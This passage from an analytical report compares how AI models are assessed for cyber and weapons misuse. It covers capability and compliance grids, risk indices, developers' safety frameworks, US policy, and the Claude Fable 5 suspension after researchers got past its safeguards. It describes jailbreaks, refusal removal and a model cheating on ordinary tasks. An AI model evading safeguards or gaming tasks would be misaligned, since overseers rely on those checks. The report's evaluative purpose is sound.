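A prompt test of a closed model can also miss a jailbreak, so it gives a lower bound. But as long as the weights stay secret, outsiders can only use the model through the developer's service, so testing that service more thoroughly brings the estimate closer to the truth.

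To measure the worst case for an open-weight model, testers would remove its refusals and repeat both sets of tests. The capability tests need repeating because altering a model can damage its abilities. CAISI did not test any model this way. This hardly matters for exploit development, because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse anyway. It matters more in biology, where refusals blocked some requests that an altered copy might answer.

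### The capability and compliance grid

With both results, an assessor can place a model in one of four cells.

| | Low compliance | High compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | The risk depends on the safeguards. Keep attacking them in tests, protect the weights from theft and monitor use. Good refusals don't justify an open release. | The most urgent case. For a closed model, restrict access or strengthen the safeguards. For an open one, warn defenders and help them prepare. |
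| **Low capability** | Little risk in this scenario for now, provided that refusals didn't cause the low score. Check that first. | Little help with harms that take skill, but perhaps a lot with harms that don't, such as harassment. Fix the safeguards before a stronger model inherits them. |

Whether capability or compliance is high depends on the scenario. In the hospital example, capability is high if the model helps the criminals reach the backup servers noticeably more often than the best model they already have. Compliance is high if they can get the help they need within their budget and before the developer bans them. Even a 2 percent compliance rate could be high if the criminals can try hundreds of times.

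A model can also be in different cells for different tasks. GLM-5.2 belongs on the right of the grid for exploit development because it never refused. Its skill at this was low compared with closed frontier models but the highest among the open-weight models available in June, which are the relevant comparison for an attacker who can't use closed models. It belongs lower on the grid for attacking a whole company network, because on average it got only to step 11 of 32 on "The Last Ones".

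An open-weight model's placement in the left column is only temporary, so an assessor should put it there only if nobody in the scenario would use an altered copy.

### Reporting before and after safeguards

An outsider can fill in the grid only if developers publish both results. Bowen and colleagues and FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) both propose that developers report evaluations from before and after they add safeguards. Without the second set of results, a developer whose model is safe only because it is weak may not discover that its safeguards are poor until it releases a stronger model.

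FAR.AI illustrated the idea with four models that are now outdated. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated the models' capability from their accuracy on WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters. It then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be weapon maker might send and recorded how often each model complied. It counted accuracy above 60 percent as high capability and compliance above 20 percent as high compliance.

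| Model (history) | Accuracy | Compliance | FAR.AI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Apparently safe behind a controlled API, if the weights stay secure |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Lower risk, perhaps even with broader access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Lower risk, perhaps even with broader access |

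GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, so a capability test alone would not have distinguished them, and a compliance test alone would not have distinguished o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Using both tests distinguishes all three models, which is the best argument for the proposal.

The cut-offs have no scientific basis, as FAR.AI says. If the capability cut-off were 50 percent instead of 60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move into the same cell as o1, and the advice would change from broader access to a controlled API. An assessor should report which side of a cut-off a model is on and how close it is.

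Reporting was inconsistent at the time. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1, Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation for R1. More than a year later, reporting was still incomplete for some models. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

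Z.ai did publish cyber scores for the next version, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. These scores measure only capability, so placing the model in the grid would also require a compliance result. They also make the GLM-5.2 assessment a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which followed two months later.

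FAR.AI also wanted government institutes to have access to models without safeguards. There has been partial progress towards this, since CAISI could test closed models without their classifiers. But CAISI had no results for versions without refusal training, so its capability scores are not quite the "before" results that FAR.AI had in mind.

### Attempts at a single number

A grid makes it hard to compare dozens of models or follow a trend, so some organisations combine the two results into one score. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, does this on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each domain, the platform gives a model a capability score for dangerous skills, a safety score for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and a risk index that combines the two.

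Such an index has to rise with capability and fall with safety. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 100, the simplest formula that does this is:

risk index = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

Concordia AI's calculation may weight the scores differently, but the simple version is enough to show how such an index works. A model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 75 gets 80 × (1 − 0.75) = 20. If the safety score fell to 50, the index would double to 40.

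The formula can give the same result for models in opposite corners of the grid. A strong model that refuses well, with a capability of 90 and a safety score of 90, gets 9, and so does a weak, compliant model that scores 10 on both. But a universal jailbreak could raise the first model's index to 90, while the second model's can never exceed 10.

The same problem is more certain with an open-weight model. One way to handle it is to multiply the safety score by a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the safeguards will hold against the attacker in the scenario. The strong model gets 9 with a factor of 1 and 90 with a factor of 0, which is about right for a skilled attacker who has the weights. The factor then matters more than any of the test results, so whoever publishes the index should state it.

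Averaging across domains can hide a dangerous one. Here are invented scores for a model A:

| Domain | Capability | Safety | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 60 | 90 | 6 |
| Biology | 80 | 30 | 56 |
| Chemistry | 50 | 90 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 80 | 9 |
| Average of the four indices | | | 19 |

Model B scores 60 for capability and 60 for safety in every domain, so its index is 24 in each domain and on average. Model A looks safer overall, although its biology index is more than twice model B's. Averaging the capability and safety scores before combining them makes model A look safer still. Its average capability is 58.75 and its average safety score is 72.5, which gives an index of about 16. This method leaves out the fact that model A is least safe where it is most capable.

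The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies instead of models, shows how an overall grade can hide differences between areas. In July, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, but its grades in separate areas ranged from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety. Z.ai's overall grade was a D-, with a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. Someone deciding whether to rely on Z.ai's own risk assessments would want to see the risk assessment grade as well as the overall one.

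Concordia AI's recent results also differ by domain. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. An overall safety score could have shown a modest improvement and hidden that stagnation. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

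That is a warning worth following up, but it doesn't mean expected harm has risen severalfold. The index has no natural unit, and nobody has shown that a model with an index of 40 causes twice as much damage as one with 20. A new version of a platform can also use different tests or weight them differently, so its results can be compared with earlier ones only if the old and new models are scored by the same method.

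Concordia AI also has a working relationship with a developer, Z.AI. Staff from the two organizations wrote the open-weight risk framework of Tse and colleagues together. This is a reason to compare Concordia AI's scores with another evaluator's, though it is not evidence that the scores are biased.

A single index can also lead people to call one model the safest overall. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model of its time because it scored lowest on one risk index. The model may well have been the safest on that index's tests, but "safest" suggests that the same is true for every use and against every attacker.

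Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports its results separately. In November 2026, it gave a single attempt a 5.7 percent chance of breaking the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon for chemical weapons and a 6.2 percent chance for biological ones. It also reported that the model cheated in 8.0 percent of runs on ordinary tasks. Averaging the three rates gives 6.6 percent, but that number would be meaningless because it mixes attacks on the model with the model's own misbehaviour. With separate results, a reader concerned about chemical weapons can compare Gemini's 5.7 percent directly with the 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

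Someone who follows a hundred models can still use a single index to choose which ones to examine. To make a decision about one of them, an assessor needs the capability and safety scores behind the index, and the result for the worst domain rather than the average across domains.

### Common misreadings

Readers can easily mistake a refusal for inability. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks that could serve good or bad purposes. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If SaferAI had counted each refusal as a failure, Opus 4.7 would have looked like the less capable model, but CAISI's results for the closely related Opus 4.8, with the classifiers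 off, suggest the opposite.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". That is fair for attackers who give up after a few refusals, but the more capable model may still be more dangerous when an attacker has a working jailbreak.

People also mistake a model's compliance with harmful requests for danger. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 was strongest on narrow technical tasks, and solved three that required several steps of exploitation and a change of approach after a failure. On the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in but solved no challenge. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits, but none of the exploits achieved arbitrary code execution.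 A test that counted only refusals would have given both models the worst possible result, the same as for a model that finished every attack.

A model's incomplete work can still help an attacker, though. A skilled attacker may need help only with the early stages, so an evaluator should record where the model stopped and ask whether the actor in the scenario could finish the task from there.

A rising safety score is also easy to misread, because it may rise only as a result of greater capability. A more capable model is often better at recognising what a disguised request is really asking for, so it may refuse more of them even if its developer has done nothing new about safety. Assessors can check for this by comparing the score with those of other models of similar ability. Suppose that, across existing models, safety scores lie close to this line:

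expected safety = 20 + 0.8 × capability

A developer's old model scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety, and its new one scores 80 and 84. The line relating safety to capability predicts exactly this 24-point rise in the safety score, so the rise is no evidence of better safety training. A rival model with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 75 is 15 points above the line, which suggests that its developer did something that improved safety.

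The new model's extra refusals will stop some people, whatever caused them, but the answers it still gives may be more useful. Suppose the old model complies with 40 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and 10 percent of its answers are correct and useful. The new model complies with only 20, but 60 percent of its answers are. The refusal rate rises from 96 to 98 percent, while the number of correct and useful answers to harmful requests triples from 4 to 12.

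## Setting thresholds and rules for action

In the last example, a developer's new model refused more harmful requests than the old one but gave attackers three times as many useful answers. A developer that decides which figure matters after seeing both will be tempted to pick the convenient one, so several large developers have written rules in advance. There are three basic kinds:

- A capability rule requires action when the model can do something dangerous.
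- A safeguard rule requires action when testers get past the safeguards too often.
- A risk rule requires action when the estimated harm is too high.

These rules can give different results for the same model. Suppose 400 criminal groups attack hospitals each year, and 2 percent succeed without the model. In this hypothetical case, the capability rule applies if a group with the model's help succeeds more than 20 percent of the time. The safeguard rule applies if more than 5 percent of groups get past the safeguards, and the risk rule applies if the model adds more than one successful attack a year.

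| Model | Groups that get past the safeguards | Success rate with the model | Added successes a year | Rule that requires action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 40% | 400 × 0.005 × 0.38 = 0.76 | Capability |
| B | 90% | 2.1% | 400 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.36 | Safeguard |
| C | 4% | 18% | 400 × 0.04 × 0.16 = 2.56 | Risk |

Model C adds the largest number of successful attacks, but only the risk rule applies to it. That result assumes 400 attempts, and nobody knows the real number. With 130 attempts, model C would add 0.83 successful attacks and no rule would apply. The cruder rules rely on fewer guesses. A developer can apply a capability rule during training, before any safeguards exist, and can repeat a safeguard test after every update.

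In practice, developers use capability results to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, and tests to check whether those safeguards hold. Senior staff then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Three developers' frameworks

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

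| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| What triggers action | "High" or "Critical" capability | Four capability thresholds, and a report on overall risk every three to six months | A "critical capability level", with an alert set below it |
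| Main evidence | Automated tests, then expert studies if needed | Tests of capability, alignment and safeguards, combined in a written argument about risk | Early-warning tests, then a written case that the risk is acceptable |
| What must follow | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | A published explanation of why the benefits justify the risks, and planned safeguards for each threshold | A response plan, and approval of the written case before release |
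| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks by users, although the company uses cyber classifiers on its products. A test result that would require OpenAI to act might therefore not cross any threshold at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

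OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

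OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a threshold has been reached. The internal safety group weighs these scores with other evidence, so they do not trigger action automatically. The group can also ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. Company leaders can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

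In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, a gap that AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised at the time. Under the framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had worked them out.

The gap became a practical problem on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra. In later expert-led tests, Astra chained unknown flaws to break out of a well-defended browser and run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a well-defended operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model the company's first Critical rating.

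OpenAI slowed its training but did not halt it completely. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then held back its largest training run until 28 August while smaller runs continued. OpenAI set out what a Critical model's safeguards must achieve in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, at first limiting the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

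The post includes one measurement of how well the safeguards resist misuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915²⁰). The case for release therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, monitoring and account restrictions around the model, and the post gives no comparable figure for these.

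OpenAI is also changing the framework itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision that would cover training as well as release. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the framework for this was still in progress. By November, a model needed one review before it moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

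### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had done so for earlier models. Anthropic applied the protections without having concluded that the model crossed the threshold. They included tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers to prevent misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

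The decision followed from the burden of proof set in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and required stronger ones if the model might be close.

This is a sensible rule when safeguards are cheap compared with the harm they prevent. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards and L the expected loss from not having them if it has. Adding them is worthwhile on average if:

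q × L > C, or q > C ÷ L

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should add them whenever q is above 2 percent. In an earlier example, a model that failed a capability test still had a 29 percent chance of having the ability.

The rule works less well when tests can rarely rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, because then every new model gets the stronger treatment and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic was approaching this point by February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). It published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway, and had promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

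### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular reports on overall risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed on 2 December. The history of Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard such thresholds are to apply.

A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets it, if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9², or 81 times.

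In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a yearly gain of about 76 times (9^1.97), compared with 81 times (9^2) for a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish these gains. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

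On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded in its published test report for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the report covers a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast gives a developer more time to prepare, but outsiders find it harder to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

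At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and misbehaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than its bug bounty participants do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company reached a narrower version of the red-teaming goal, for biological and chemical weapons classifiers.

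The plan for this threshold does not include a pause in releases, but Anthropic announced one on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### What the US government requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Accounts of US policy differ on how much a developer has to do, so the order itself is worth reading.

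Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, describes this as access for 30 days before deployment. The order's wording is looser about length, because 30 days is the maximum and a developer could offer three. It is stricter about timing, because the period comes before release to the trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does.

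This part of the order is voluntary for developers and sets no penalty for staying out. Section 3(c) rules out using it to create a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. The government's other powers, such as the export controls it applied to Claude Fable 5, don't come from this order. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk, by contrast, are binding and carry fines.

The order does bind federal agencies. They must strengthen their own cyber defences, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must help operators such as rural hospitals get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. For the hospital in the running example, that help might matter more than the testing.

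A classified threshold is hard for developers to train towards, but outsiders can't check whether it is sensible or which models have passed it. It also covers only cyber capability, so a model could be very useful for making biological weapons and still not be covered.

The order moves the lead on frontier testing from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and gives NIST a consulting role. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI still publishes assessments of open-weight models, as it did for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but the results for unreleased American models may stay classified.

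The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more than cybersecurity but is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are set.

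### When to reassess a deployed model

A decision to release a model depends on conditions that can change afterwards, even if the model doesn't. Under OpenAI's framework, a model needs a new assessment if the company allows fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features that make the old reports inapplicable. An update or a smaller distilled model also needs one if it turns out to be unexpectedly capable. Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule, with risk reports every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

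New tools and fine-tuning methods can make a model more capable than it was when tested, so OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound and monitors new techniques. If a new scaffold greatly improves similar models, an assessor should repeat the capability tests with that scaffold, because repeating only the jailbreak tests would miss the gain in capability.

A price cut can matter as much as a new skill, though OpenAI's examples don't include one. Suppose each attempt on the hospital costs $100 and has an independent 1 percent chance of success. The criminals' $5,000 buys 50 attempts, which give them a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the price falls to $10, they can make 500 attempts and their chance rises to 99 percent.

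An incident can show that an assumption was wrong. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all such reinforcement learning runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Other developers with similar models should check their own assumptions after an incident like this.

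Sometimes a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had set a threshold for. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's safeguards to new ways of breaking widely used encryption, which do not appear in its four thresholds.

A stronger rival changes the baseline for judging risk, because withdrawing a hosted model achieves less if attackers can download an equally capable one. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in this situation, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition means little if the rival is an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve any risk report that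 relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

An assessor can make reassessment easier by recording the assumptions behind the decision. For the hospital, the assumptions might be that an attempt costs at least $50, that nobody has published a universal jailbreak, and that no open-weight model reaches the backup servers in more than a tenth of runs. When one of these stops being true, the assessor knows which test to repeat.

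### Criticism of the frameworks

Critics complain that the thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or at what capability they would pause development. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is vague enough that two careful readers could disagree about whether a model meets it.

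Developers argue that precise rules go out of date. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale between a tested model and the next threshold. The company later found that it could not establish such a margin with any confidence from its tests, and dropped the number. This is a fair reason not to fix test scores years ahead, but a weaker excuse for being vague about a model that is about to launch, because the developer could still publish beforehand which results would make it delay the release.

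Developers also judge themselves. The chief executive who approves Anthropic's risk report is also responsible for the company's revenue, and OpenAI's leaders are in the same position. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one check on the misalignment assessment is a review by Claude, which is hardly independent. METR's review is much better evidence, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the research threshold. But Anthropic could redact confidential information from what METR published, and the redactions covered its forecasts for future models.

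The most serious complaint is that Anthropic weakened its commitments in 2026. Its earlier policy promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now promises to delay only when it clearly leads the field or when all its close competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe. It has not promised to wait if several companies are close together and some are careless, a situation that is at least as likely.

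Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, but concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises nobody will keep. Without the strict promise, however, a company has less reason to build safeguards quickly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and supports the rewrite, explains that such policies were supposed to make companies hurry, because they could not train the next model without the safeguards.

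Much therefore depends on whether a company would have kept the strict promise once doing so became expensive. The events of 2026 are some evidence for flexible rules, since OpenAI slowed its training before it had rated any model Critical, and Anthropic paused releases without a written rule that clearly required it. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to pause at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve itself (Amodei, 2026).

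## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do everything the researchers had made Fable 5 do. The government was worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was describing what an attacker had gained from this particular failure.

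### From restricted access to safeguards

Anthropic had avoided this argument in April by restricting the release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, based on its capabilities alone. According to Trend Reader's (2026) summary of the company's test report, the tests covered finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and planning break-ins, and the model was meaningfully better than earlier Claude models at helping with cyber operations. AISI's tests supported the same conclusion. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's current safety policy covers cyberattacks by users, so the restriction looks more like the company's judgement than the result of a written rule.

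A decision like this doesn't depend on anyone finding a jailbreak. The developer assumes that safeguards might fail, so it limits who can use the model. The drawback is that most defenders can't use it either.

In June, Anthropic tried to serve both groups with one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Everyone else got Fable 5, which launched with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

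Fable 5's safety therefore depended on its safeguards in a way that Mythos Preview's had not. The most important were the cyber classifiers, which Anthropic later described in detail. They sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
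| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

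The line between the two middle categories is hard to draw. Whether a search for flaws counts as high-risk depends on how hard the flaws are to find, which nobody may know until the model has looked. It also depends on what other models can do, so the line should move as those models improve. The Amazon finding concerned this kind of search.

### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
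| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells administration officials about its findings |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
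| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The most detailed account of the first days is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials to share its report. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning, but it isn't clear whether any of them had their own evidence.

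Officials then spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. A letter imposing the controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

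The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and citizens of allied countries, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Some of its foreign-born staff needed the models for their work.

Several facts that would help in judging the decision are still uncertain. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. If so, Anthropic had some chance to respond before the government acted. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* says it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic.

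The government never published its full reasons. Politics may have played a part, since the government had already quarrelled with Anthropic over AI regulation and military uses of the company's models, and the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether it did.

### What the evidence showed

Anthropic accepts that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The sources who described the report to Axios also said that the researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat.

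Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models and reported that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work inside Fable 5's safety margin and none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos 5.

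This was the right comparison because it measures what an attacker gained beyond tools that were already available. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and it named the models that succeeded without saying how often they did, how many false alarms they raised or how much direction they got. Direction matters because a flaw is much easier to find when somebody has pointed to the right file.

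The comparison also can't show whether the same prompts would get Fable 5 to do tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do, because its success at a task that Haiku 4.5 can do isn't evidence either way. Amazon might have stopped after a few easy flaws because the technique didn't work on harder ones, or because a few were enough to make its point.

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, testers can directly measure how much of Mythos 5's capability the technique unlocks in Fable 5. Suppose they collect 50 difficult flaws, of which Mythos 5 finds 40 and the best widely available model finds 5. They then try Fable 5 with the technique. If it finds 6, the bypass is narrow and gives an attacker almost nothing new. If it finds 35, the safeguards have largely failed, even if the first examples looked ordinary. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique capability. It may have run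 a test like this, but it published no such numbers.

Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this one known technique, not to variations on it or jailbreaks in general. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

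When Fable 5 blocks a request, it passes the request to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, a user whose request is blocked may still get the answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. On Anthropic's account, therefore, the new classifier did little to reduce the danger from the reported examples. The classifier would matter more if the technique could expose flaws that are harder to find, which Anthropic denies.

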